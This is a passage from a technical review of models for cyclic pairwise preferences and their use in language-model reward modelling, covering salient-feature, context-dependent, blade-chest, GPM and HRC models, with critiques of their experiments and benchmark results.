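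The cycle disappears if the description of an outcome includes the alternative. "Taking a when b was on offer" and "taking a when c was on offer" are then different outcomes and can have different values. Three outcomes (a instead of b, b instead of c, and c instead of a) tie for first, each with a 5/9 chance of getting the larger prize. The three opposite choices tie for last, each with a 4/9 chance. Koch and colleagues prove more generally that utilities of this kind satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice under risk, including transitivity, when preferences are defined over these full descriptions.

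They also state when the shorter description is safe. If the utility treats the two options alike, choices between pairs are transitive for all lotteries only if the other option's payoff enters through a term that is the same whichever option the person picks. Such a term can change the utilities, but it cancels when they are compared and so doesn't affect the choice. Similarly, a linear φ reduces Tversky's rule to a comparison of separate scores.

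Data that contain only pairwise choices cannot contradict a ranking of these more fully described outcomes, because no annotator ever chooses between "A instead of B" and "B instead of C". Koch and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that decision-makers can also compare choices across different situations, for instance when a government can afford a policy in only one of two cities. Preference datasets for language models rarely include comparable questions. The redescription therefore shows that a person with cyclic choices need not be incoherent, but it does not determine which of three replies to send.

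When the task is to choose one option from a known set, Koch and colleagues suggest treating the whole set as the context. The context is then the same for every comparison within the set, so cycles are impossible, but the preference between two options can now depend on a third. In one of their examples, lottery a always pays 1, lottery b pays 1 half the time, and the value of taking a falls as the payoff of a third lottery rises. The person prefers a to b if the third lottery pays 1 a quarter of the time, and b to a if it pays 1 three-quarters of the time, even when the third lottery cannot be chosen.

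## Utilities that depend on which features stand out in a pair

In the salient feature model, the feature weights stay fixed and the pair determines only which features count. Bower and Balzano also assume that one true ranking, which uses all the features, underlies the choices. They treat cycles as distortions of that ranking and fit the model to recover it.

### The salient feature model

The analyst starts with a list of d features and knows each item's value on every one of them. Let x_k be the value of item x on feature k, and w_k the weight that people give this feature. For each pair, let S(x, y) be the t features on which x and y differ most. The choice probability is

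P(x beats y) = σ(Σ w_k (x_k − y_k)), where the sum runs only over the features k in S(x, y).

Here u(x; y) is the sum of w_k x_k over the selected features. If t equals d, every feature counts in every pair, and the model is a Bradley–Terry model with one score per item. Bower and Balzano regard the ranking by these scores as the true ranking.

With equal weights, replies A, B and C from the earlier example form a cycle at t = 1, with each preference at 95%. At t = 2 the cycle remains, but each preference weakens to 73%. At t = 3 the replies tie.

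The rule selects features by the size of the difference, regardless of their weights. A feature with zero weight can therefore be selected over one that matters, and at t = 1 the model would then predict 50%. The selection also depends on units, since the same difference is a larger number in metres than in kilometres. Bower and Balzano deal with this by rescaling every feature to have the same spread.

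The sharp cut-off is harder to defend. Suppose x leads y by 3 points on accuracy and trails by 2.9 on warmth, and both features have a weight of 1. At t = 1, the model predicts that x wins 95% of the time. If the gap in warmth grows to 3.1, the prediction drops to 4%. Real judges are unlikely to change their minds so abruptly.

### Fitting the weights

For each comparison, the software subtracts the features of y from those of x and sets every difference outside S(x, y) to zero. A logistic regression without a constant term then takes these masked differences as inputs and finds the weights that make the observed choices most probable. In the example with t = 1, A beats B with log-odds of 3 and leads by 3 points on accuracy, so the weight of accuracy is 1.

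The selection depends only on features the analyst already knows, so the sum inside σ is linear in the weights. This makes the loss convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum. Bower and Balzano point out that Makhijani and Ugander had proved a convex loss impossible for a different class of models that produce cycles. The model also needs only d weights however many items there are, and it can predict choices between items that no annotator has seen.

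Unlimited data determine the weights if and only if the masked differences span the feature space, meaning that any change to the weights alters the prediction for at least one pair. The three replies meet this condition at t = 1 because each feature decides one pair. They fail it in the full-feature model because every reply's scores add up to 4, so raising all three weights by the same amount raises every utility equally and changes no prediction. Masking can thus make weights easier to identify, but if a feature stands out in no pair, no amount of data will reveal its weight, even though the true ranking depends on it.

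Bower and Balzano also prove how fast the estimates improve when the pairs are drawn at random. With m comparisons, the error in the weights is, with high probability, at most a constant times

(e^b / λ) × √(d log d / m).

The number b is the largest utility gap in any pair. Large gaps make the weights harder to estimate because choices become nearly certain, and it takes many judgments to tell a 99% preference from a 99.9% one. The number λ measures how much an average comparison reveals about the combination of weights that the data cover worst.

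λ is small when a feature is rarely salient. If a feature decides only 1% of the pairs at t = 1, about 100 of every 10,000 comparisons carry information about its weight. When b and λ do not depend on the number of features, d, about d log d comparisons are enough for a fixed accuracy. When a single feature decides each pair, λ is at most about 1/d, and the requirement rises to about d² log d even if every feature decides an equal share of the pairs. For ten features, that is ten times as many comparisons.

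Accurate weights can still misrank items that are nearly equal. The number of comparisons that guarantees the right order for two items grows with the inverse square of the gap between their full-feature utilities, so halving the gap quadruples that number.

### Tests on simulated choices

Bower and Balzano first simulated 100 items with 10 features, drawing the features and weights at random. Selecting few features produced cycles and pairs in which the lower-ranked item usually won. Both disappeared at t = 10, where the model uses all the features.

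They then simulated between 100 and 51,200 comparisons at t = 1 and fitted both models. The salient feature model's error fell at the rate the theorem predicts, roughly halving with each fourfold increase in data, and stayed well below the theorem's bound. The full-feature model's error did not fall with more data. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) gives a general explanation. With more data, a Bradley–Terry fit gets closer to the Bradley–Terry probabilities that are nearest to the actual choice probabilities, as measured by KL divergence, but the weights that give those probabilities may differ from the true weights.

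Since the simulated choices followed the salient feature model, they test the fitting method, not the theory of how people choose. When the true t was 3, assuming 2 or 4 gave roughly equal errors, but assuming 1 gave the largest error of all ten settings. An analyst who selects too few features can therefore do worse than one who ignores salience.

### Legislative districts and shoes

The main test on human judgments uses data from Kaufman, King and Komisarchik, who asked people which of two US legislative districts was more compact, a property that matters in gerrymandering disputes. In one set of three districts, P beat Q in every judgment and Q beat R in 67%, but P beat R in only 70%. Strong stochastic transitivity would require 100%. Bower and Balzano suggest that how far each outline departs from a convex shape is one of the features that stand out most when people compare P with either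 Q or R, but that Q and R look so similar that people have to consider every feature.

They trained on 5,150 comparisons of 94 pairs, with 27 features per district, and tested whether the fitted weights could reproduce people's complete rankings of other districts. They chose t = 2 using a separate set of rankings by 13 people. The table gives the average rank correlation, which is the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. RankNet is a neural network that gives each district one score, which need not be a linear function of the features.

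| Who ranked the districts | Full-feature model | RankNet | Salient feature model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 298 students, lawyers, judges and others | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 103 online workers | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Undergraduates, set 1 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Undergraduates, set 2 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Undergraduates, set 3 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Undergraduates, set 4 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
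| Undergraduates, set 5 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.42 |

The salient feature model beat the full-feature model on six of the seven sets, averaging 0.35 against 0.21. The seven sets are not independent, because the same four undergraduates made all five of the undergraduate sets and the other two groups ranked the same districts as each other. RankNet averaged 0.28, about halfway between the two models, even though it cannot produce a cycle. The full-feature model may therefore do worse partly because it is linear.

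At t = 2, two of the 27 features were never selected in the training pairs, so the data could not determine their weights. Bower and Balzano added a penalty on large weights to the loss, and this penalty set both weights to zero. The same two features had some of the smallest weights in the full-feature fit, which suggests that omitting them had little effect.

The district data contain no evidence of a cycle. People had compared all three pairs in 48 triples. Of these, 17 violated strong stochastic transitivity and 3 violated the moderate condition, but none violated the weak condition. Some of the strong violations may be noise, because with about 55 judgments per pair, a win rate has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points. The model's best result on human data therefore comes from choices that it treats as distorted but that show no cycles.

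Selecting salient features did not improve predictions on the second dataset, in which people saw pictures of two shoes and picked the one that was more open, pointy, sporty or comfortable. On easy pairs, such as a slipper and a high heel, the salient feature model predicted 73% to 78% of the majority choices correctly, against 73% to 80% for the full-feature model. On hard pairs, it predicted 56% to 60% correctly, against 58% to 60%. The best values of t averaged between 550 and 663 of the 990 features, depending on the question, so the model kept more than half of the features on average. Each question also named the property to judge, which may have made other features less likely to attract attention. No three shoes were all compared with one another, so the dataset cannot show whether these judgments ever cycle.

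### Learning how the weights shift

In all these tests, the analyst supplies the selection rule and the data choose only t. Bower and Balzano name learning the rule as future work. A method by Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, avoids the sharp cut-off by letting the weights shift gradually with the options on offer. Someone choosing between two expensive restaurants might care more about the wine and less about the speed of service. The shift is a linear function of the average features of the options, so for a pair the weights are

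w + A(x + y)/2,

where A is a d × d matrix. Each entry of A says how much a higher average on one feature raises or lowers the weight of another. The loss is still convex, but the model has d² + d parameters instead of d.

For pairs, the log-odds that x wins split into two parts:

v(x) − v(y) + ½ xᵀ(A − Aᵀ)y, where v(x) = wᵀx + ½ xᵀAx.

The first part is a difference between two ordinary scores. Only the second part can produce a cycle, and it is zero if A is symmetric, that is, if price affects the weight of speed exactly as much as speed affects the weight of price. A feature's effect on its own weight only makes the score v nonlinear.

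This matters for interpreting the district data, which Tomlinson and Benson also analysed. Shifting weights fit significantly better than fixed ones with six features that Kaufman, King and Komisarchik had identified as good predictors of compactness, but not with all 27 features. With six features, A has 36 free parameters, of which 21 only make the score v nonlinear and 15 can produce cycles. The significant improvement may therefore come from a nonlinear score rather than from context.

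Tomlinson and Benson also fitted a mixture of several groups of people, each with its own fixed weights. With six features, the mixture mispredicted 33% of held-out choices, compared with 38% for shifting weights and 40% for a single set of fixed weights. It also had the lowest error with 27 features, but by a small margin. Disagreement between people about compactness could therefore explain the data at least as well as salience does. The comparison doesn't show much about how well the models predict choices on new pairs, because the data were split at random and about 96% of the judgments concern the same 94 pairs. A flexible model can do well on such a test by memorising how people usually judge each pair.

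*DeepHalo* (2026) uses a neural network to learn context effects from item features. The network adds up an option's base utility, its interactions with every other option, and effects that involve larger groups of options. For items without features, it can approximate any context-dependent choice function. The modeler doesn't have to guess a rule, but the network has to learn from data all the structure that the rule would have provided.

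### A human-like model of choice

Salience is only one way in which stable utilities might produce unstable choices. De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities*, start from a psychological model by Howes and colleagues in which people do the best they can with imprecise information:

1. The person estimates how good each option is, with some random error.
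2. The person also compares the options feature by feature, noticing only which is higher or that they are about equal. These comparisons are occasionally wrong.
3. The person combines both kinds of information with a general sense of what options are like, and picks the option with the highest expected utility.

The comparisons add information because the estimates are unreliable. Suppose that 70% of people prefer a trip to Paris and 30% a trip to London, both with free coffee. Adding a third option, the London trip without coffee, might raise the share choosing London with coffee to 40%. People's utilities have not changed, but London with coffee is now clearly better than another option, which is a reason to think that it is good.

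Such a person can also have cyclic preferences. Replies A, B and C have equal total scores, so the estimates favour none of them on average. But B beats A on two of the three features, A beats C on two, and C beats B on two. If the features carry equal weight and vary to a similar extent, someone who notices only which reply is ahead on each feature will tend to choose B over A, A over C and C over B. The salient feature model predicts the reverse cycle, because under that model one large lead outweighs two small ones. An experiment with such replies could distinguish the two explanations.

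The exact choice probabilities are too slow to compute, so De Peuter and colleagues trained two neural networks on simulated choices to approximate them. They then fitted the person's feature weights and the noise levels to human data. A second version adds the weight shifts of Tomlinson and Benson. The next table shows how the models performed on the six-feature district data. The loss is per held-out choice, and predicting 50/50 every time would give 0.693. The rank correlation compares the fitted utilities with six rankings that people made separately.

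| Model | Loss per choice | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full-feature Bradley–Terry | 0.638 | 0.16 |
| Salient features | 0.637 | 0.22 |
| Shifting weights | 0.614 | 0.29 |
| Human-like model | 0.627 | 0.62 |
| Human-like model with shifting weights | 0.610 | 0.53 |

The salient feature model predicted choices no better than the full-feature model here or on the three other datasets, which covered hotels, cars and rental properties. Its advantage in recovering the rankings was also smaller than in the original experiment.

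The human-like model's correlation of 0.62 means its utilities put about 81% of pairs in the same order as the people who ranked them. That is a large improvement, but it depends heavily on how De Peuter and colleagues set up the fit. Without restrictions on the noise levels, the correlation was −0.17, which is worse than random. They tuned the restrictions on one of the six rankings and then included that ranking in the test. The chosen setting also held the error in people's utility estimates near 25, although the prior they used to train the networks made values above about 6 very unlikely. They report p < 0.001 from a Wilcoxon test across the six rankings, but six values per model cannot produce a p-value that small, so the test may have counted repeated runs of the fit as separate data.

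They suspect that the restrictions were necessary because participants had slightly different ideas of compactness. The pairwise data pool 388 people who made 12 or 20 choices each, far too few to fit each person separately. The property dataset has enough, with between 530 and 1,060 choices per person. De Peuter and colleagues used each model to select 25 informative questions per person from this dataset and predict the remaining answers. Both versions of the human-like model predicted better than the alternatives throughout. This is better evidence that the model describes individuals, but each question offered three properties, so it does not show whether the model predicts anyone's cycles between pairs.

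### Whether a true ranking lies underneath

Whether cycles distort a true ranking can affect which reply a system sends. Suppose reply X leads reply Y by 3 points on accuracy but trails by 2 on both warmth and brevity, and all three features have a weight of 1. If people decide by the feature that differs most, 95% of them will pick X. But Y has the higher full-feature utility, so a system that treated full-feature utility as the true ranking would send Y.

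Pairwise choices cannot justify overruling 95% of judges. The choices can determine the weights, but not whether the judges care about the sum of all the weighted features. An analyst who believes in a true ranking would fit the same weights and predict the same choices as one who doesn't.

Rankings of many items at once provide some outside evidence. In the district data, 20 pairs appear in both the comparisons and the rankings, and the majority preference differs between the two for four of them. Distortion would produce such reversals, but four pairs are few, and narrow majorities can flip by chance. A consistent ranking also does not prove that the underlying preferences are consistent, because a ranking cannot contain a cycle. Bower and Balzano extend their model to rankings of several items by again selecting only the features on which those items vary most, so under that model salience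 could distort a ranking of 20 districts as well.

Compactness is also an unusually favourable case. Kaufman, King and Komisarchik found evidence that most people agree on how to rank districts, and US law treats compactness as something everyone understands. People who judge chatbot replies have less reason to agree on how much accuracy to give up for warmth. Shah and Wainwright rank items by their average chance of beating the others, so the choices define the ranking and no hidden ranking has to be assumed. This method ranks X above Y.

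Some judges may not have a settled preference. In the model of *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), a person has several priorities, each favouring one feature, and feels conflicted when the salient features support different options. The paper cites experiments on kidney allocation in which participants frequently chose an explicit "undecided" option, and others on moral dilemmas in which many reported feeling conflicted. Most preference datasets record such conflict as a preference for one option. Letting annotators answer "undecided" would help distinguish conflict from salience, because someone who overlooks the smaller differences between X and Y has no reason to hesitate.

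## Utilities with a learned term for the rival option

Salience models need a list of features, and for chatbot replies nobody has a complete one. An annotator may react to a quality that no analyst thought to measure. A model can instead learn from the comparisons themselves how each option affects the value of its rivals. The simplest such utility is

u(x; y) = r(x) + a(x)·b(y).

Here r(x) is a score for x that doesn't depend on its rival, and a(x) and b(y) are short lists of learned numbers. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Loosely, b(y) describes what kind of rival y is, and a(x) describes how x gains or loses against different kinds of rivals.

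The choice probability depends on the difference between the two utilities,

s(x, y) = u(x; y) − u(y; x) = r(x) − r(y) + a(x)·b(y) − a(y)·b(x),

and P(x beats y) = σ(s(x, y)). Swapping x and y turns s into −s, which makes it a skew-symmetric score, so the two chances of winning always add up to 100%. A language model that takes both replies in one prompt offers no such guarantee, because its verdict can change with their order.

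The r terms cancel around any loop of options, so a cycle has to come from the last two terms. These also cancel if a(x) is the same multiple of b(x) for every option. A cycle therefore requires that options' effects on their rivals not be proportional to their sensitivity to those rivals.

### Three models with the same pair score

Chen and Joachims proposed the blade-chest model in 2016. Spearing, Tawn and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data*, describe each competitor x as having a score r(x) and two vectors, a blade a(x) and a chest b(x). A competitor gains an advantage when its blade lines up with the opponent's chest. Another version uses the distance between blade and chest instead of their dot product. Expanding the squared distances gives the same two dot products, doubled, plus terms that each depend on only one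 competitor and can be absorbed into r(x). The two versions can therefore represent the same win rates.

*Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2019) presents the context-dependent random utility model (CDM), which covers choices from sets of any size. Each option's utility is a sum of terms, one for every other option in the set. In the low-rank version, each term is the dot product of a target vector for the option and a context vector for the rival. For a pair, this is the formula above without r(x). Omitting r(x) does not make the model less expressive, because if the first entry of every target vector is 1, the first entry of the context vectors can encode an ordinary score.

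Zhang and colleagues brought this kind of score to language models with their General Preference Model (GPM). A language model processes the prompt and one response and outputs a vector with an even number of entries, which GPM treats as pairs (p, q). Each pair contributes

p(x)q(y) − q(x)p(y)

to the score, so the p entries are a(x) and the q entries are b(x). A further small network uses the prompt to set how much each pair of entries counts.

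| Model | a(x) and b(x) | Source of the numbers | Can it score a new option? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blade-chest | Blade and chest | Fitted separately for each option | No |
| Low-rank CDM | Target and context | Fitted separately for each option | No |
| GPM | p and q entries | Computed from the text by a language model | Yes |

The last column matters most for training an AI system, because a policy keeps producing responses that no annotator has seen. A blade-chest model cannot score such a response until someone has compared it with others. Tomlinson and Benson's shifting-weights model can score new options, and its cyclic part has the same form, with the analyst's features as b(x) and a learned matrix that turns them into a(x).

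GPM also takes little compute to run. A network that takes two responses at once needs at least 4,950 runs to compare every pair among 100 responses. GPM needs 100 runs, one per response, plus a few multiplications per pair.

### Cycles as arrows in a plane

With one pair of entries (p, q), each option is an arrow in a plane, and the score has a simple geometric meaning:

s(x, y) = (length of x) × (length of y) × sin(angle from x to y),

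with the angle measured anticlockwise. An option beats every rival whose arrow lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own.

Three arrows of length 1, spaced 120° apart, form a cycle. Each score is sin 120° = 0.87, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability σ(0.87), or 70.4%. The three probabilities add up to 2.11, which is more than any mixture of rankings can produce. Arrows of length 2 would raise each probability to 97%.

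Now suppose that a reply E is better than A, B and C in every respect. No arrow in the plane can represent it. The score is linear in each arrow, so

s(E, A) + s(E, B) + s(E, C) = s(E, A + B + C),

and three equal arrows 120° apart add up to zero. E's three scores must then also add up to zero, and they cannot all be positive. Changing the angles or lengths doesn't help, because whenever three arrows in a plane form a cycle, some positive multiples of them add up to zero.

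This is not an exotic case: GPT-4 stood above such a cycle in the chatbot votes that Gharat and colleagues analysed.

With a second plane, E can beat A, B and C while they keep their cycle in the first. A, B and C share one arrow in the second plane, so they tie with one another there. E has no arrow in the first plane, and its arrow in the second lies a quarter turn clockwise from theirs. If the arrows have length 1, E beats each of them 73% of the time. For an even number n of options, n/2 planes can reproduce any table of scores. With 100 options, that takes 50 planes and 10,000 numbers, although the table has only 4,950 independent entries. GPM restricts which preferences it can represent only because Zhang and colleagues use between one and four planes.

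### Giving the ranking its own number

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) returns to the full formula with r(x). Its Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) adds an ordinary reward to GPM's score. The arrows have length 1, which limits their contribution, so an option beats every member of a cycle if its reward is far enough above theirs.

Huang and colleagues justify the design with a theorem on dominant options like E. The first part, that GPM can represent a cycle with a better option above it if and only if it has at least two planes, is correct. The proof doesn't establish the second part, that however many planes GPM has, some cycle will leave no room for a dominant option. It fixes the arrows of the cycle's members, giving each member the same arrow in every plane, and shows that no further arrow beats them all. But training can move those arrows. The same cycle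 fits in one plane with longer arrows, which frees the other planes for the dominant option.

Matching the exact win rates within a cycle, and not just who beats whom, can use up every plane. But GPM with one more plane can represent any preferences that HRC can, apart from the limits each model puts on lengths, because the ordinary reward is itself an extra plane in which one entry is r(x) and the other is constant. The difference is that HRC pushes toward solutions that contain a ranking.

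This push seems to help on artificial data. Huang and colleagues used prompts with four responses, where three formed a cycle and the fourth beat them all. Accuracy first rose from about 50% to 75% as the models learned to recognise the dominant response, then toward 100% as they learned the cycle. HRC learned the dominant response faster than a two-plane GPM and ended with higher accuracy. A one-plane GPM failed to capture the cycle, as the geometry predicts. Huang and colleagues do not report a Bradley–Terry result, but a fixed ranking could get five of the six pairs right, or 83%.

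HRC's reward is supposed to capture the ranking, and its arrows are supposed to capture the cycles. For example, suppose the log-odds are 2 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 0.6 for C over A. Define each option's reward as its average log-odds against all three options, with zero for itself. The rewards are then 0.47 for A, −0.33 for B and −0.13 for C. The reward differences around the loop are 0.8, −0.2 and −0.6, and subtracting them from the log-odds leaves a cyclic part of 1.2 for every pair. For any three options, the cyclic part is a single number, equal to one third of the sum of the log-odds around the loop.

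Comparisons alone do not determine this split. Spearing and colleagues prove that, in a model with a skill for each competitor and an adjustment for each pair, the data determine the skills only after the analyst sets the adjustments for enough pairs to link all the competitors. They set every adjustment that involves competitor 1 to zero. With A as competitor 1, the example gives skills of 0 for A, −2 for B and 0.6 for C. This convention ranks C first and averaging ranked A first, but both versions predict exactly the same choices. A system that sent the reply with the highest reward would therefore send a different reply depending on the convention.

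HRC relies on averaging, and it separates ranking from cycles cleanly only if the arrows average to zero. Huang and colleagues checked this on a trained one-plane model and found an average arrow of about (0.13, −0.51), which has length 0.53. Since no arrow is longer than 1, the arrows must be heavily bunched on one side. The part meant to capture cycles therefore also ranks responses, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

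### Fitting the vectors

Fitting uses the Bradley–Terry loss, with the pair score replacing the difference in utility. The GPM and HRC software first divides the score by 0.1. If the prompt-dependent weights are all 1, three arrows 120° apart therefore give each win a probability of 99.98% instead of 70.4%.

Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss for separate scores, this loss is not convex. Reversing every arrow leaves all the scores unchanged because the two minus signs cancel, so the original and reversed arrows have the same loss. Halfway between them, every arrow has length zero and the model no longer represents the cycle. A convex loss would be no higher at this midpoint than at the two solutions, but this loss is higher there when the preferences form a cycle.

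Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that the problem is much more general. Suppose a model gives every option a list of numbers and computes the choice probability from the two lists by some function f. If f allows a cycle, the loss can't be convex in those numbers. A short argument shows why:

1. In a cycle, f(A, B), f(B, C) and f(C, A) are all above ½, so each has a loss below −log ½.
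2. Averaging the three pairs of lists gives (m, m), where m is the average of A, B and C.
3. An option has an even chance against itself, so f(m, m) = ½ and the loss there is exactly −log ½.
4. A convex loss would be no higher at the average than the average of the three losses, which contradicts line 1.

Makhijani and Ugander also assume that rescaling both lists leaves the probability unchanged. Even the Bradley–Terry model violates that assumption, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

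The theorem still allows some models to have a convex loss. The salient feature model has one because it learns a single set of weights for known features. The full CDM, which has a separate number for every ordered pair of options, also has a convex loss, but it learns nothing about one pair from another.

Another approach is to fit the table of pair scores directly. The loss is convex in the table's entries, and a model with few planes corresponds to a table of low rank, meaning that every row is a combination of a few vectors. Limiting the rank would make the problem non-convex, but an analyst can instead limit the sum of the table's singular values, which keeps the problem convex and tends to produce a low-rank table. The analyst can then extract the vectors from the fitted table. The result still covers only options that appear in the data.

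Seshadri and colleagues prove that, with n options and m observed choices, the expected squared error of the full CDM's estimates is at most a constant times (n² − n − 2)/m. For 100 options the numerator is 9,898, so the bound is useful only with far more than ten thousand choices.

Their guarantee also requires data that identify the model, which pairwise comparisons never provide. If x gains one unit of utility in the presence of y and y gains one unit in the presence of x, the choice between them stays the same, but both become more attractive relative to a third option z when all three are offered. Seshadri and colleagues prove that choices from sets of a single size can't determine the CDM's parameters, and that the same holds for every blade-chest model. If annotators also picked the best of three, and the data covered every pair and every triple from at least four options, the full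 CDM would be identifiable. With pairs alone, an analyst can trust the predicted win rates but shouldn't interpret individual blade or chest vectors.

The lack of convexity matters less for neural networks. A Bradley–Terry reward model built on a language model already has a non-convex loss, so switching to GPM does not lose any guarantees that depend on convexity.

### Majority votes and clustered pairs

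Since a convex loss was out of reach, Makhijani and Ugander chose a model for its simplicity instead. In their majority-vote model, each option has an odd number of learned attributes, and a noisy comparison takes place on each one. The option that wins most of these comparisons wins overall. With three attributes, on which x wins with probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃,

P(x beats y) = q₁q₂q₃ + (1 − q₁)q₂q₃ + q₁(1 − q₂)q₃ + q₁q₂(1 − q₃).

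Among the three replies scored on accuracy, warmth and brevity, A beats B 95.3% of the time on accuracy, 11.9% on warmth and 26.9% on brevity, so it wins on at least two attributes only 34% of the time. The result is a cycle in which B is preferred to A, A to C and C to B, each 66% of the time. The cycle runs in the same direction as for the judge who picks one feature at random, but that judge's limit of two-thirds does not apply to a majority vote. Makhijani and Ugander show that three attributes are enough to produce cycles of any length and strength, and any win rates among three options.

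Spearing and colleagues replace the vectors with a separate adjustment to the log-odds of each pair. The adjustments take only a few distinct values, and the model estimates from the data how many values there are and which pairs share one. Competitors can share skill levels in the same way. In all nine American League baseball seasons they studied, this model predicted held-out games better than Bradley–Terry and the earlier models with cycles. However, baseball teams play each other often, while most pairs of chatbot replies are compared at most once.

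Spearing and colleagues also point out a danger of ignoring cycles. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80% of the time, Bradley–Terry gives the three replies equal scores only when each pair is judged equally often. If annotators judge A against B twice as often as the other pairs, the fitted scores are 0.24 for A, 0 for C and −0.24 for B, even though the replies and preferences are the same. A model with a term for the rival option can match all three win rates, and when it does, the number of judgments per pair doesn't matter.

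### How Zhang and colleagues made their cycles

GPM's most striking result is its 100% accuracy on all four cyclic datasets that Bradley–Terry reward models could not fit. The significance of this result depends on how the datasets were created.

Zhang and colleagues started from UltraFeedback, a collection of AI-generated ratings of responses on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for sets of three responses to the same prompt that would form a cycle if the criterion changed between pairs. For instance, honesty might favour A over B, truthfulness B over C, and helpfulness C over A. They labelled each pair with the response that won on that pair's criterion and trained the models on the labels alone.

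The rival option does not affect anyone's judgment in these data. Every label follows from a utility u(x; c) that equals the rating of x on criterion c. If the model received the criterion along with each pair, one score per response and criterion would fit every comparison. The researchers created the hidden context in these datasets by withholding the criterion from the model.

The direction of such a cycle can depend on which criterion decides each pair. In the example of the three replies, the company guidelines led to A being preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. If brevity decides between A and B, accuracy between B and C, and warmth between C and A, the same scores produce the reverse cycle. A model trained only on the replies and the labels has to learn the direction from the labels.

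That makes it important to know whether GPM can predict cycles it hasn't seen, and the experiment does not establish this. Each dataset has between 216 and 363 instances, and training went through them 50 times. Zhang and colleagues say they measured accuracy on the training dataset "but with different comparison pairs", without explaining how those pairs relate to the ones used in training. The 100% accuracy confirms that GPM can store a cycle, which the geometry already implies, but it is not evidence that GPM can recognise a cycle among responses to a new prompt.

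Zhang and colleagues also give two examples of cycles that supposedly arise without a change of criterion. One concerns three responses to a question about the Mississippi Arts Center, with average ratings of 3.5 for A, 3.25 for B and 4.25 for C. The cycle requires B to beat C, but B is rated higher than C only on truthfulness. They explain that some evaluators prefer B to C while others prefer C to A, so the cycle would come from pooling people who disagree. They report no votes for either example.

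### Benchmark gains without cycles

The stronger evidence for GPM and HRC comes from general tests of reward models. RewardBench tests whether a model prefers the better of two responses, and most of RewardBench 2 tests whether it picks the best of four. Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues each started from the language models Gemma-2B and Llama-3.1-8B and trained their models on about 80,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

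| Test, starting model and source | Bradley–Terry | GPM, one plane | GPM, two planes | HRC, one plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma (Zhang and colleagues) | 74.85 | 80.33 | 80.43 | – |
| RewardBench, Gemma (Huang and colleagues) | 79.76 | 80.99 | 80.79 | 82.20 |
| RewardBench, Llama (Zhang and colleagues) | 90.56 | 91.37 | 91.60 | – |
| RewardBench, Llama (Huang and colleagues) | 90.46 | 91.14 | 91.08 | 91.84 |
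| RewardBench 2, Gemma (Huang and colleagues) | 55.93 | 55.32 | 56.40 | 57.63 |
| RewardBench 2, Llama (Huang and colleagues) | 70.10 | 70.08 | 69.69 | 70.95 |

The 7.44-point gain that Zhang and colleagues report on Gemma with three planes mostly reflects a weak Bradley–Terry baseline. When Huang and colleagues reran the comparison with one plane, GPM scored almost the same as before but Bradley–Terry scored 4.9 points higher, which cut GPM's lead from 5.48 points to 1.23. On RewardBench 2, GPM is no better than Bradley–Terry in three of the four comparisons.

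On RewardBench 2, HRC beats the best GPM by 1.23 points with Gemma and beats Bradley–Terry by 0.85 points with Llama. These margins are small, given that each Gemma average has a standard error of about 1.3 points, estimated from the number of test items that the reported percentages imply. The error in the difference between two models is smaller because they answer the same items. Design details matter about as much as the choice of model. When Huang and colleagues removed the fixed arrow length from the two-plane Llama version of HRC, its average rose by 0.58 points to 71.25, higher than any complete HRC model.

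The HRC paper highlights a 0.98-point lead over GPM, with both starting models, on the part of RewardBench 2 where several answers are equally correct. Every score reported for this part is a multiple of 1/102, so the lead is one test item in both cases.

Neither benchmark requires a model to represent cyclic preferences. A reward model that gave every good answer one score and every bad answer a lower one would be perfect on both. The gains from GPM and HRC therefore can't come from cycles in the test questions. If cycles contribute to the gains at all, they must do so through training, where inconsistent labels might distort a single score more than they distort a score with a term for the rival option.

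A more ordinary explanation is that the extra outputs give the model more freedom even when it produces no cycles. If all the arrows lie within half a turn, their order around the circle is a ranking, but the win rates need not follow the Bradley–Terry pattern. An arrow at 0° beats one at 90° more clearly than it beats one at 170°, so GPM can represent data like Xing's, where the majorities follow a ranking that single scores get wrong. Another is that GPM limits the size of its scores, which may prevent overfitting. Counting how often a trained GPM's scores form cycles among several responses to the same prompt would help separate these explanations, but neither Zhang and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues report such a count.

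### Training a policy on pair scores

Both teams also used their preference models to train language models by self-play. In each round, the policy generates five responses to every prompt, and the preference model estimates each response's average chance of beating the others. Training then makes responses with high averages more likely. Over many rounds, the process is meant to approach an equilibrium policy, which no other policy beats more than half the time.

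Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B for three rounds and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4-turbo. They also used a variant of self-play that averages scores instead of win rates. With GPT-4-turbo as the judge, policies trained on GPM had a higher win rate than those trained on Bradley–Terry in all 12 comparisons. But the GPM policies also wrote longer answers, which AI judges tend to favour. After the benchmark's correction for length, GPM was ahead in only 2 of the 12. In the most extreme case, answers averaged 3,249 tokens under GPM and 1,969 under Bradley–Terry.

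Huang and colleagues changed the training as well as the preference model. Their method, Dynamic Self-Play Preference Optimization (DSPPO), weights the two parts of HRC's score differently in each round t:

(1 + λ/√t) × reward part + (1 − λ/√t) × arrow part.

The idea is to teach the policy general quality before finer preferences that may cycle. The next table gives win rates in percent after three rounds. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length. The Arena-Hard figures are win rates against an older version of GPT-4 on difficult prompts.

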